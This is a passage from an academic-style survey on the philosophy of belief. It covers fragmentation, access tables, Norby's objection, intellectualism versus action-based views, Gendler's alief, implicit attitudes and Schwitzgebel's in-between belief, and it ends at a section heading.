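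A one-state theorist might say that the host's second question raised Lucille's credence by suggesting the answer. We can test this by having the host ask whether the name was Marta. If Lucille was only following his suggestion, she should agree to Marta as readily as to Gretl. If she says no to Marta and yes to Gretl, she already had the information, and the question made it available.

The table doesn't directly show what Lucille believes. According to its first row, there is a 0.80 chance that the name wasn't Gretl, but she isn't confident that it wasn't; she just can't think of the name. Elga and Rayo discuss a similar case, in which someone knows how to spell "dreamt" but can't think of an English word ending in "mt". If high credence on some row were enough for confidence, this person would be confident both that "dreamt" is such a word and that it isn't. If confidence required high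 credence on every row, the person wouldn't be confident that it is, which also seems wrong.

They therefore attribute a set of beliefs and desires to someone when it would lead us to expect behaviour similar enough to what the whole table leads us to expect. Lewis, by contrast, counted a claim as believed if it was true according to at least one fragment. So people who agree that minds are fragmented can still disagree about what a particular person believes.

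### Two opinions about rain

The agent who bet on both rain and no rain may have two coherent belief states, one at the office and one at home. If so, each bet was fair by the credences she had where she bought it, and she is certain to lose money only because she bought the two bets in different belief states.

This explanation uses four numbers, but her purchases revealed only two of them. An observer can ask her for both credences in both places and compare her answers with what each explanation predicts:

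| Explanation | Rain, at the office | No rain, at the office | Rain, at home | No rain, at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One incoherent state | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| One coherent state with noisy answers | about 0.6 | about 0.4 | about 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| Two coherent states | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

New evidence would show how separate her belief states are. Suppose a colleague at the office tells her that the barometer is falling, and a falling barometer is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Her credence in rain at the office should rise from 0.7 to about 0.82. If the news also changes the state she uses at home, her credence there should rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. If it is still 0.5 when she gets home, the news changed only the state she uses at the office.

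Suppose instead that she answers 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain wherever she is. A fragmentationist could still say that she has one coherent state for questions about rain and another for questions about dry weather. The first would include a credence of 0.3 in no rain, but no question could reveal it, because asking her about dry weather would bring up the other state. Unless the hidden 0.3 affected something else she did, such as whether she watered the garden, describing her as having two states would just be a complicated way of saying that her credences are incoherent.

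### Thinking with a divided mind

Elga and Rayo developed their decision theory for people who don't know all of logic. In their main example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. It is clearly reasonable for him to look. But coherent credences, as decision theorists usually define them, give every logical truth a credence of 1. If Watson had such credences, he would already be certain of the answer, and looking wouldn't be worth the small effort.

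Requiring Watson to respect only obvious entailments doesn't fix this if he has a single credence function. To respect an entailment is to have no more credence in the premise than in the conclusion. For example, Watson would have to be at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy. The weaker requirement is meant to let him be wrong about difficult theorems, but a long proof is a chain of obvious steps. If his credence never drops at any step, it can't be lower at the end than at the start. If he gives the axioms 0.99, he must give the theorem at least 0.99.

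Elga and Rayo's solution is to spread Watson's logical competence across the rows of his access table. On each row, he has to get the logic right only for the sentences he is attending to, a requirement they call local coherence. Each obvious step of a proof can then be available to him in some circumstance, even if there is no circumstance in which all the steps are available.

Even local coherence is quite demanding. The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci gave Elga and Rayo the example of a poker player considering whether the next card from a full deck will be an ace or a heart. Her credence is 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. Local coherence requires her credence in "an ace or a heart" to be exactly 16/52, though many sensible players would be slightly off.

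Each row's credence function is still fully coherent, which raises the question of how Watson can doubt a logical truth. Elga and Rayo follow Stalnaker in treating the doubt as one about what words mean. People use "and" and "or" differently in some possible worlds, and if a sentence is complicated enough, Watson can be unsure whether he is in a world where it expresses a truth.

They also treat thinking as something Watson can choose to do. Moriarty's associate offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a certain long sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, equivalent to saying that it is sunny, that it is windy and that it is not both. Suppose Watson's initial credence in it is 0.3. Taking the bet at once is worth 0.3 × £100 − £5 = £25. But if thinking would settle the matter and costs him the equivalent of £1, he should think first. That is worth 0.3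 × £95 − £1 = £27.50, because he would pay for the bet only if the sentence turned out to be true.

Watson then attends to the sentence one piece at a time. As he attends to each piece, its logic becomes available on every row of his table, until he sees that the whole sentence must be false and declines. He can use the same expected-utility rule to choose what to think about next. An unexamined part of the sentence is probably a better choice than a part he has just finished with or a happy childhood memory.

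Deciding whether to think also takes thought, and deciding whether to make that decision takes more. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this regress and accept that at some point a person just has to choose.

### Too much logic inside each fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023) argue in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (*Philosophical Studies*) that even if beliefs are divided into fragments, people would still know far too much logic within each one. Suppose a student knows a few axioms and, in the same fragment, knows the general rule that if "A" and "if A, then B" are both true, then "B" is true. In every possible world that fits this fragment, the axioms are true and the rule holds, so whatever follows from the axioms by any number of uses of the rule is also true. The student would therefore effortlessly know theorems that take pages to prove.

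A fragmentationist could reply that the axioms and the rule are never in the same fragment. Bjerring and Tang know of no findings in cognitive science that suggest minds are so finely divided. And if minds were, someone who knew that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, might be unable to conclude that it has many fountains, which is the kind of simple reasoning Elga and Rayo wanted to explain.

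Bjerring and Tang doubt another explanation, that the student knows the rule in general but doesn't recognise every instance of it. People do miss instances of rules they know, usually when they can't make out the structure of a long formula. But Bjerring and Tang have assumed that the student understands the sentences involved, so they don't see what would stop her from recognising the instance.

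Elga and Rayo could say that the agent hasn't attended to the conclusion. Bjerring and Tang reply that some conclusions only recombine what she already has in mind. If she is attending to S and T, and has just inferred "S and T", it would be odd if she couldn't also infer "T and (S and T)". Her attention must fail at some point between that sentence and one that fills a page, but Elga and Rayo don't explain where.

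This is a serious problem for the view that fragments are sets of possible worlds, but less of a problem for the general idea that people have several belief states. Lucille's difficulty with Gretl's name has nothing to do with logic. If a fragment is instead a collection of stored sentences, it can contain some axioms and a rule without containing all the theorems. But then the credences within a fragment might not be coherent, so a decision theory that relies on coherent credences would no longer apply.

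### Norby's objection

A more general objection is that fragments don't explain anything. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby adapts Lewis's story to a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north–south, that Banana Street runs east–west and that the two are parallel. Magellan's directions sometimes fit the first two beliefs and sometimes fit the third.

According to what Norby calls the classical view, people who believe something are disposed to act as if it is true, but Magellan often lacks this disposition. Fragmentationists therefore revise the principle to say that people who believe something are disposed to act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active.

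As far as Norby can see, calling a fragment "active" means only that it is guiding behaviour, and saying that a fragment guides Magellan's behaviour means that he is disposed to act as if the beliefs in it are true. With that definition, the principle becomes the claim that when Magellan is disposed to act as if Apple Street runs north–south, he is disposed to act that way. This is trivially true and doesn't explain anything about Magellan.

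The fragmentationist could replace "active" with a description of the conditions under which people use particular beliefs. Psychologists have found that memories come back more easily if a person has used them recently or rehearsed them often, or if there is a good cue. Someone who can't remember the capital of Oregon may get it from the letters "Sal". But Norby says that if we can predict from these findings when Magellan will use each belief, we no longer need to mention fragments.

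He also doesn't think that fragments correspond to known divisions of memory. People seem to remember facts about animals and facts about tools using different systems. But a picture of an octopus may remind someone of facts about octopuses without reminding her of facts about spiders. Suppose she believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they aren't arachnids and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. She could be as inconsistent as Magellan while storing all these beliefs in the same system.

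The fragmentationist might retreat to a weaker principle, that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true in some circumstances. Norby argues that this fails to separate belief from acceptance, which is treating a claim as true for a particular purpose. In his example, based on one of Stalnaker's, a listener hears someone say, "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat." The listener knows that the tooth isn't gold but plays along to keep the conversation moving. During the conversation, he acts as if the tooth is gold, just as the weaker principle says a believer would in some circumstances, but he doesn't believe it.

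On the classical view, belief is easy to tell apart from acceptance, because a believer acts as if the claim is true across a wide range of circumstances. Norby allows that a fragmentationist might distinguish them in another way, such as by how the state arose, but he thinks this would miss a real difference in what the two states do. He also concedes that the classical view seems to offer no account of Magellan's case.

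### How to make fragmentation testable

Defenders of fragmentation take seriously the worry that their view could be trivial. Egan writes that there should be some pattern of behaviour that would make it wrong to attribute a system of beliefs to someone. Elga and Rayo want the rows of an access table to be fine enough to account for as much of the person's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to describe it systematically.

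Suppose we ask someone the same yes-or-no question in ten situations, five at home and five at the office. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Ignoring noise, if she has a single unchanging belief state that gives a definite answer, only two patterns are possible: ten yeses or ten noes. If she has one such state for home and another for the office, four patterns are possible. If she can have a different state for each situation, all 1,024 patterns are possible, so no answers could count against this last view.

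A theorist who limits the agent to two states can still fit all 1,024 patterns by sorting the situations after hearing the answers, with the yeses in one group and the noes in the other. So the theorist has to say in advance which situations go together, or group them by something other than the answers. The theorist could then use three answers from home and three from the office to predict the other four. A guesser has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right.

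This suggests an answer to Norby's first point. In Lewis's case, "active" could mean something an observer can check, such as "when he is on the train". Norby would say that being on the train then provides the whole explanation. But attributing a belief state to Lewis also lets us predict which of his responses will go together. If he points along the tracks for north because he believes that they run north–south, he should also expect the evening sun to come through the train's side windows. On Nassau Street, he should expect the sun to set at the end of the street. Someone who had only seen him point could predict both expectations. She couldn't predict from a list of the cues for each separate memory that they would change together. If Lewis pointed along the tracks but expected the sun to set straight ahead of the train, she would have evidence that no single belief state was guiding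 him there.

Higher stakes can help separate belief from acceptance. If someone offers the listener $100 to say truthfully whether the tooth is gold, he will stop playing along and say it isn't. If someone on the train offers Lewis $100 to point north, he will still point along the tracks, and Lucille can't come up with Gretl's name for any amount of money. This test makes the difference between belief and acceptance partly a matter of degree. A lawyer who has spent months arguing that her client is innocent might be hard to classify, as she would be on most theories.

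### Fragments as structures in memory

Elga and Rayo take no position on what goes on inside the head. They compare information to a book that arrives promptly after someone orders it. The buyer may not care whether the seller had it in a warehouse or printed it on demand. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, by contrast, think that fragments are separate stores in human memory. They contrast this with a "web of belief", in which all of a person's beliefs form one network that guides everything the person does.

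In Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, people automatically notice and try to resolve a contradiction within a single store of beliefs, but a contradiction between stores can last for years. New information normally changes only one store at a time. Several stores can contain copies of the same belief, so correcting one copy leaves the others unchanged. The beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to change. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think this is why people might believe experts who told them that 2 + 2 doesn't always equal 4, but wouldn't believe experts who told them they were bad people.

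They also propose rules for which store a person uses. Each store has a heading, usually a place, and a new place normally opens a new store. Suppose you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert. The word goes into your Bar Bert store, and you will remember it faster if something reminds you of the café. Later, at Cafe Cat, a friend tells you some news about Bar Bert, which goes into your Cafe Cat store. When someone next mentions Bar Bert, you will tend to open the Bar Bert store and may not recall the news.

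If the store for your surroundings doesn't have what you need, you try one headed by the topic, then one headed by something else you have noticed, then the store you used most recently, and finally the largest. Bendaña and Mandelbaum support parts of this account with experiments on memory, including evidence that people recall things better in the place where they learned them.

If Bendaña and Mandelbaum are right, the answer to Norby's question is that a fragment is active when the person has opened that store, and we can often predict which store that will be from where the person is and what they have just been doing. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe their rules as speculative. There are also so many ways of selecting a store that researchers may always find one that fits what somebody has already done.

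Egan doubts that the account can deal with Ron, who plays well but advises badly in the same place. Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow any concept to become a heading if it matters enough to the person. Ron might therefore have one store for playing and another for advising, but he would then have to keep both open at once.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also admit that they have no idea how to tell a poorly organised memory from a poor search of it. Lucille might have two stores, only one of which contains Gretl's name, or one store that she can't search properly without a cue. This difference matters more for psychology than for the dispute about belief states. Either way, information that guides her answer to one question is unavailable when she answers another, and the one-state view doesn't allow for that.

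### Whether it can be rational to be divided

People with fragmented beliefs miss conclusions that they have the information to draw, and can lose money on a set of bets that each seemed fair. But Egan argued in 2008 that they would not always be better off with unified beliefs, because fragmentation can limit the damage from unreliable ways of forming beliefs.

Suppose a driver in a desert sees what looks like water ahead and can't help believing that it is water. Such beliefs are right 80% of the time. Telling her passenger gains her 1 if she is right and loses her 1 if she is wrong, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Pouring away her spare drinking water to lighten the car gains her 1 if she is right and loses her 10 if she is wrong, so it is worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. If her belief guides everything she does, she will do both, for a total of −0.6, but if it guides only what she says,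 she will keep the water, and the total will be 0.6.

A driver with a single credence of 0.8 would also mention the water ahead and keep her supply. So the argument works only for people who can't hold their first impressions that tentatively, and Egan offers it specifically for agents stuck with unreliable ways of forming beliefs. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think we are all like this to some extent. They favour the controversial theory that people automatically believe whatever they read or hear, and reject it afterwards only if they have the time and attention.

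Egan also compares two people whose evidence strongly supports a claim. One consistently disbelieves it, while the other believes it in one fragment and suspends judgement in another. The divided person is responding better to the evidence. A unified person who believed the claim would do better still, but this may not be possible for everyone.

Limited memory and attention give people another reason not to use everything they know at once. Someone who knows the streets of both Baltimore and New Brunswick needs only Baltimore's when driving there. She is doing well if she recalls only those, but badly if she recalls only New Brunswick's. We can therefore criticise some patterns of fragmentation without criticising all of them.

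A less clear case is a student who becomes convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything, and then goes to play billiards. Egan suggests that it may be rational for her to keep the philosophical belief for seminars and her ordinary beliefs for billiards. But he also finds it plausible that a belief backed by good evidence should be available for more purposes rather than fewer. The philosopher Carolina Flores pointed out to him that these two ideas can conflict. If the arguments against causation are good, the student's evidence supports using her conclusion everywhere, but her interest in hitting the ball gives her a reason to use it only in seminars.

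On Elga and Rayo's theory, an agent should keep thinking as long as the likely benefit outweighs the effort, which often means becoming more unified. The theory doesn't settle what people should do when they find that two of their belief states conflict. Egan thinks that comparing the evidence for each belief and dropping the less well supported one is a good start. Philosophers have detailed theories of how a unified agent should respond to new evidence, but he notes that they have nothing comparable for fragmented agents. An obvious rule would be to update every belief state on everything the agent learns. For the driver in the desert, that would mean letting the belief about water guide what she does with her own supply.

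## The view that either words or actions show the real belief

Fragmentationists hold that beliefs can guide both of a person's conflicting responses. Other philosophers think that only one shows what the person believes, and that the other comes from habit, emotion or something else that isn't belief. If they are right, some people who seem to have two belief states have only one. But these philosophers disagree about whether people's words or their actions show what they believe.

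### Juliet

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the research more closely than most people and finds the case for equality compelling. She has often argued for equality vehemently, and this position fits her liberal views on other subjects.

But when Juliet looks at her class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. When a black student makes an insightful comment or hands in an excellent essay, she is more surprised than she would be if the student were white or Asian, although her black students do these things just as often. Her bias affects her grading and the way she leads discussions. On a committee to hire an office manager, she needs more evidence to believe that a black applicant is intelligent. She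 also expects less wit from a black cashier.

Juliet may know all this about herself and want to change. She sometimes makes a point of reading black students' comments generously, but she can't keep that up all the time, and the effort can turn into condescension.

The usual explanations for a conflict between words and actions don't work well in Juliet's case. She isn't lying. She doesn't have to be changing her mind either, because she could undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. If she were only half confident in equality, she would presumably argue for it with less conviction.

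Schwitzgebel counts Juliet as a case of in-between belief. The philosophers he disagrees with mostly want a definite answer.

### Belief as sincere judgement

Intellectualism is the view that people believe what they sincerely say and consciously judge to be true. On this view, Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, and her contrary reactions come from habit or association.

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, finds versions of intellectualism in several philosophers, including Saul Kripke and L. Jonathan Cohen. Kripke proposed that if a normal English speaker sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection, the speaker believes it. Cohen held that to believe a claim is to be disposed to feel that it is true when considering it, whether or not one is willing to act on it. Intellectualism makes it easy to see how people know their own beliefs. Juliet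 can find out whether she believes the races are equally intelligent just by asking herself whether they are.

The view also fits some of the ways we respond to mistakes. Schwitzgebel describes Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but still drives towards it the next two mornings. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman, discussing a similar case, argued that it would be out of place to call such a person ignorant or try to argue him out of his mistake. Ben already accepts that the bridge is closed. Schwitzgebel replies that we might well remind Ben of the email or tease him for thinking that the bridge was open, and that we can criticise Juliet for her assumptions about black students.

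The best argument for intellectualism is that beliefs must respond to evidence in a way that reflexes don't, and only judgement responds well enough. Tamar Gendler, who defends a version of the view, says that beliefs are subject to immediate revision when a person's overall evidence changes. A visitor on a glass floor will stop judging that it is safe as soon as a guard tells her it is cracked, but she may go on trembling even after he tells her it is sound.

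Stephen Stich added that beliefs combine freely to produce new conclusions. Suppose a linguist's brain uses a rule of grammar to process sentences, but she isn't aware of the rule. She also believes that if the rule holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken. She still can't conclude that he is, because the rule isn't available to her reasoning. Stich took this as a sign that the rule isn't one of her beliefs.

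Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, replies that judgement responds to reasons less than this argument requires, and that unreflective behaviour responds more. In one of his examples, Rich says there is nothing wrong with eating meat. No description of the meat industry changes his mind, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would, even if he saw only what people had already told him about. In another, Thomas believes watertight proofs that there are different sizes of infinity only after reading them several times.

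Reflection doesn't always make judgements more accurate, either. In an experiment that Marley-Payne cites, Halberstadt and Levine asked half of a group of basketball experts to analyse their reasons before predicting the result of a game. Those experts did worse on the whole than the ones who just made a prediction.

A baseball fielder can run to where a ball will land without being able to say where that is. Marley-Payne also describes a rally in the 2006 Wimbledon final in which Roger Federer hit three backhands down the line to keep Rafael Nadal on one side, then two hard shots to the other side. When Nadal's return fell short, Federer won the point with a sharply angled shot. He used what he knew about Nadal and adjusted to each return, but he had no time to deliberate consciously. Even Ben's mistake is fairly intelligent, since he will change his route to pass the deli if he wants a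 bagel on his way to the closed bridge.

These examples show that intellectualists can't require beliefs to respond to all evidence, or to respond at once, without ruling out many sincere judgements. If they require only some response to evidence, many unreflective states will qualify too. In a commentary on Marley-Payne's paper, Schwitzgebel agreed with this but said that it wasn't quite conclusive, because judgement might still respond to reasons much better overall than unreflective states do, and intellectualists could try to explain exactly how.

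### Belief as what guides conduct

On an action-based view, a state is a belief because of how it guides what people do. The philosopher David Hunter applied this idea to people who reject their own beliefs. He argued that someone can believe that her race is superior and judge that belief to be false, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish that she didn't. Juliet would then have a racist belief and a sincere judgement that contradicts it.

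Marley-Payne's version is more permissive because he counts any sufficiently sophisticated state that guides action as a belief, including the states behind people's judgements. He suggests that people believe things relative to tasks, so Juliet could believe in equality relative to the task of debating but not grading. This proposal is close to Elga and Rayo's access tables.

Schwitzgebel's pragmatic argument is about how we should use the word "belief". He thinks that neither the facts about people like Juliet nor ordinary usage settles whether to call their judgements beliefs, so we have to choose. He wants to keep "belief", one of the most important words in philosophy, for the most important thing it could plausibly refer to. He thinks that how people generally live and react matters more than what they endorse on reflection, which we can call their "judgements".

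He illustrates this with Daniel, a graduate student who says passionately that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid people. Daniel tips generously and tries to be nice to them, but he comes across as condescending. He naturally defers to doctors and lawyers. He would hardly notice a well-dressed man interrupting a poorly dressed customer in a shop, but he would think the reverse rude. When Daniel's grandmother asks whether he really believes what he says about respect, she is asking about the rest of his life, because she already knows what he would say in an argument.

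Schwitzgebel argues that philosophers would let Daniel off too easily if they told him that he had the right belief because he sincerely endorsed the right sentence. They would also encourage everyone else to check their beliefs by asking what they are inclined to say, which usually gives a flattering answer.

Gendler, Zimmerman and Karen Jones have suggested that the opposite wording may do more good, because people might be more willing to look at their biases if we first grant that they believe in equality. Schwitzgebel considers the evidence too mixed to settle this. Marley-Payne adds that the wording affects the people Juliet treats unfairly, who may find it easier to organise against discriminatory beliefs than against unfortunate reflexes. So even people who accept the pragmatic approach can disagree about which wording it supports. The approach also concerns what to call Juliet's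 states, and gives us no new information about what is going on in her head.

A more serious problem for an action-based view is that Juliet's judgement also affects what she does, including how she votes, whom she argues with and when she tries to correct herself. The philosopher Keith Frankish points out in his commentary on Marley-Payne's paper that Juliet might campaign for rules to ensure fair grading and willingly follow them. Her bias also affects some of what she says, such as an unguarded remark that a student isn't very bright. Because her judgement and her bias each influence both her words and her actions, we can't settle what she believes by preferring actions to words.

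Schwitzgebel makes a related objection to Hunter, which is that someone who judges a claim to be false has already stopped, in one important respect, treating the world as if the claim were true. If Juliet argues against the claim that black people are less intelligent whenever it comes up, she lacks many of the dispositions of someone who believes it. It would also be very odd for her to say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but I think that belief is false."

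Some beliefs hardly affect anything except what people say. A reader of Marley-Payne's paper gave the example of occasionalism, the doctrine that God directly produces every effect that ordinary objects seem to cause. Someone who accepts it and someone who rejects it will boil eggs the same way. If we ignored what they said, we could not tell their beliefs apart.

### Fear on a glass walkway

Gendler's version of intellectualism includes an account of where the contrary behaviour comes from. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) opens with the example of the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A newspaper reporter saw one visitor clutching the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, unwilling to move towards the transparent centre.

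Gendler says that visitors who step onto the walkway believe it is safe, because nobody would willingly step onto it if they had even a slight doubt. Her reason is too strong, since people often take small risks for fun, but most visitors surely do think the glass will hold. She says the visitors also have an alief, a mental state that links a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Something in a person's surroundings or thoughts triggers it automatically. On the Skywalk, the alief consists of the sight of a drop, fear and an urge to retreat.

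An alief, unlike a belief, can produce an urge without a desire. A visitor may feel the urge to retreat even if she very much wants to walk across. Having an alief also doesn't require her to accept anything as true.

Gendler once left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash from a friend at a meeting. While telling him how helpful the money was because she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for the wallet to put the money in. Unlike Egan's friend in the power cut, she had the relevant fact in mind, since she was talking about it. She would have bet that the wallet was at home, and she takes bets of this kind as a sign of what a person believes.

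### Whether alief is one kind of state

The examples of alief are rather mixed. They include fear, disgust at fudge shaped like dog faeces, and reaching for a missing wallet. Egan suggested to Gendler that an alief might just be a combination of a thought, a feeling and an urge. She replied that needing three words to describe a state doesn't show that it has three separate parts. Separate beliefs and desires may develop out of earlier bundles like a baby's "mother", comfort and sucking.

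Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, notes that the parts of an alief seem to work in sequence. Seeing the drop makes the visitor anxious, and the anxiety makes her hesitate. If so, the best explanation of her behaviour may have to mention each part and how it leads to the next. Nagel allows that the term "alief" could still be useful if the parts are connected in some distinctive way, such as one that produces action without desire.

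Eric Mandelbaum, who also defends fragmentation, poses a dilemma in *Against alief* (2013). If an alief represents that something is the case, for instance that the walkway is dangerous, it is unclear how it differs from states that psychologists already recognise, such as beliefs. But if it consists only of associations, it can't explain what people do. Someone who thinks of glass and then of danger hasn't yet thought that the glass is dangerous, since she might be thinking that it protects her from danger.

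Albahari (2014) accepts alief as a real category but thinks it explains less than Gendler claims. Thompson argues that the reasons for adding alief to our list of mental states would justify adding many others, and prefers to use only belief and the other states already on the list.

The idea of alief fits the Skywalk case much better than it fits Juliet's. Schwitzgebel himself agrees that a person trembling on a glass floor believes it will hold, because the conflict affects only a narrow range of her reactions. She won't conclude that the people behind her are about to die. But Juliet's bias also affects her judgements about a student's essay or an applicant's ability, so calling all of it a habit leaves out much of what she thinks.

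### Whether gut reactions respond to reasons

Psychologists use the term "implicit attitudes" for evaluations that show up in people's automatic reactions, whether or not people endorse them. If these attitudes respond to reasons as beliefs do, intellectualists have a weaker case for treating Juliet's implicit attitudes as something other than beliefs.

Nagel discusses an experiment in which people draw cards from four decks to win play money. Two of the decks pay well at first but lose money overall. Bechara and colleagues found that players began to sweat slightly before drawing from the bad decks, and to favour the good ones, while they still could not report any difference. By about the 50th card the average player had a hunch, and by about the 80th most could explain it. Other researchers replied that the questions players were asked were too crude to detect what they already knew. But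 they agreed that players could use this knowledge to choose well without consciously thinking of it.

Gendler could say that these gut reactions are beliefs because they respond to evidence. Nagel notes that this would be hard to reconcile with Gendler's idea that beliefs have to fit a person's considered view.

Conscious judgements can also change for bad reasons. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Those paid $1 were more enthusiastic about the tasks afterwards than those paid $20, apparently because they needed another way to justify what they had said. In a similar experiment, Gawronski and Strack found that a small payment changed people's stated attitudes but not their implicit ones.

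Olson and Fazio produced the reverse pattern. They showed white Americans a long stream of images and words that often paired black faces with positive words. The participants didn't notice the pairings, and their answers to questionnaires about race didn't change. But on a test of how quickly they recognised positive and negative words after seeing a face, the usual bias against black people disappeared. The effect lasted at least two days.

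This shows that experience can change implicit attitudes, but not that they respond to reasons. A pleasant word next to a stranger's face is not evidence of anyone's intelligence. The same doubt applies to a study that Marley-Payne cites, in which seeing admired black people and disliked white people reduced bias. He also cites a study in which white students became less biased over time while sharing a room with a black student. This is better evidence because the students could learn something from living with their roommate.

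Beliefs should also be sensitive to the word "not". Paul Rozin and colleagues had people label two bottles of sugar, one with the words "not sodium cyanide, not poison". According to the blog post *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, this label bothered people because the process behind their reaction ignored the "not". In *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs* (2016), Alex Madva argues more generally that a state is a belief only if it is sensitive to logical words such as "not" and "if". He argues that implicit attitudes seem to fail this test, though he acknowledges gaps in the evidence.

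This is a better argument for intellectualism than the claim that gut reactions ignore evidence, but it depends on how many implicit attitudes behave like the reaction to the label. *A Patchier Picture Still* (Stammers 2017) challenges the claim that every implicit attitude is less responsive than any belief. Someone who associates a skull and crossbones with danger may react to it whatever the label says, while some of her other unreflective reactions follow from what she has learned.

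### Belief and opinion

Unlike Gendler, Daniel Dennett used "belief" for the states that broadly guide what we do and how we react, and "opinion" for mainly verbal states. A dog can have beliefs in this sense, but not opinions, because it doesn't have language. In these terms, Juliet has the opinion that the races are equally intelligent, but whether she believes it depends on much more than her willingness to affirm it.

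Dennett and Gendler can therefore agree that Juliet has two states of different kinds and disagree about which one should be called belief. Frankish calls both states beliefs. His "basic beliefs" work automatically and come from kinds of mental structure we share with other animals, while his "superbeliefs" belong to conscious, controlled thinking.

Frankish distinguishes the two kinds of belief by how they guide behaviour. Juliet's reflective belief in equality affects her behaviour when she consciously recalls it, while her automatic, biased belief operates by default. The two can contradict each other for years because they belong to largely separate systems of reasoning. He thinks the distinction is useful in practice, since an argument is more likely to change a reflective belief than an automatic one.

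Marley-Payne doubts that two systems are enough. People's snap judgements can conflict with their considered ones, and what they can picture can conflict with what they can describe. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton are also hard to divide between two systems. Pointing north from Nassau Street is no more automatic or less verbal than pointing north from the train, so neither response is an obvious candidate for mere opinion or alief. Choosing between words and actions doesn't help when both sides of a conflict include both, as they do here.

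### Changing the stakes and the time

Suppose Juliet says that two students with the same past marks, one black and one white, have equal chances of getting the higher mark in a test that a computer will grade. We let her choose between a prize if the black student does better and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. We then adjust the number of red balls, as the engineer's colleague did, until she has no preference. If she uses her judgement that the chances are equal, she should have no preference at about 50 red balls. Assume that her bias alone would lead her to have no preference at 35.

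None of these philosophers has made predictions about this exact test, but their views suggest the following results:

| View | Five seconds to choose, $2 prize | Ten minutes to choose, $200 prize | What a result of 35 would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectualism with alief | About 35 | About 50 | Habit or association |
| Two kinds of belief | About 35 | About 50 | An automatic belief |
| Her conduct shows her real belief | About 35 | About 35 | What she really believes |
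| Fragmentation | Depends on the setting | Depends on the setting | One of her belief states |

Gendler and Frankish would expect the same behaviour, so this test can't show whether Juliet's bias is a belief. The test could distinguish both their views from that of a fragmentationist who says in advance that Juliet uses one belief state when teaching and another when debating. The fragmentationist would expect 35 in the classroom even after ten minutes, and 50 in a debate even after five seconds. Researchers have paid people for correct answers in related experiments, and have compared language models' stated probabilities with their choices.

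Even if an intellectualist is right about Juliet, a higher prize might not move her from 35. The prize gives her a reason to be accurate, but it doesn't help her identify which of her impressions to distrust. If she spends the ten minutes rereading the students' essays, the black student's may look weaker to her, and she won't know that there is anything to correct.

If she does move to 50, an action-based theorist can point out that a carefully considered bet is a small and unusual part of her behavior, since she grades hundreds of essays a year with no money at stake. The ten minutes may also have changed her mind about these two students. If so, her final answer is a poor guide to what she believed beforehand.

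## The view that some cases have no yes-or-no answer

Schwitzgebel thinks we could know everything about someone like Juliet and still be unable to say simply that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. On his view, we don't have to choose between her words and her actions. He introduced this idea of in-between belief in *In-Between Believing* (2001), where he argued that such cases are common.

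### Matching a stereotype

Dispositionalism is the view that believing something is just having certain dispositions. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) identifies those dispositions using the idea of a stereotype, a cluster of properties people tend to associate with something. Tigers stereotypically have stripes and four legs, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of a hot-tempered person consists of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight. To be hot-tempered is just to fit that stereotype well enough, and Schwitzgebel thinks belief works the same way.

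His standard example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Some of the dispositions in its stereotype are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer. Others involve feelings, such as surprise at finding no beer there, or reasoning, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief, but some are more central than others.

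A missing response doesn't always count against someone having a belief. Joe might know about the beer but keep quiet because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel excuses him in both cases because the exception covers only a narrow range of circumstances, and Joe will act like any other believer once the guest or the bomb has gone. If Joe denied having beer with no reason to lie, we would expect other mismatches too, and would conclude that he didn't realise it was there. There is no exact rule for telling excuses from real mismatches, but Schwitzgebel's rough test is to reject any excuse that would make the generalisation about how believers act useless.

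In *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, Rowbottom (2007) imagines a skater who is sure the ice is thin but would love to see someone fall through it. The skater shudders and moves warily, but he warns nobody and never corrects people who say the ice is safe. He lacks many of the dispositions stereotypical of believing that the ice is thin, yet he clearly believes it. Schwitzgebel can treat the skater's malice as another excuse for lacking them.

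### Geraldine's profile

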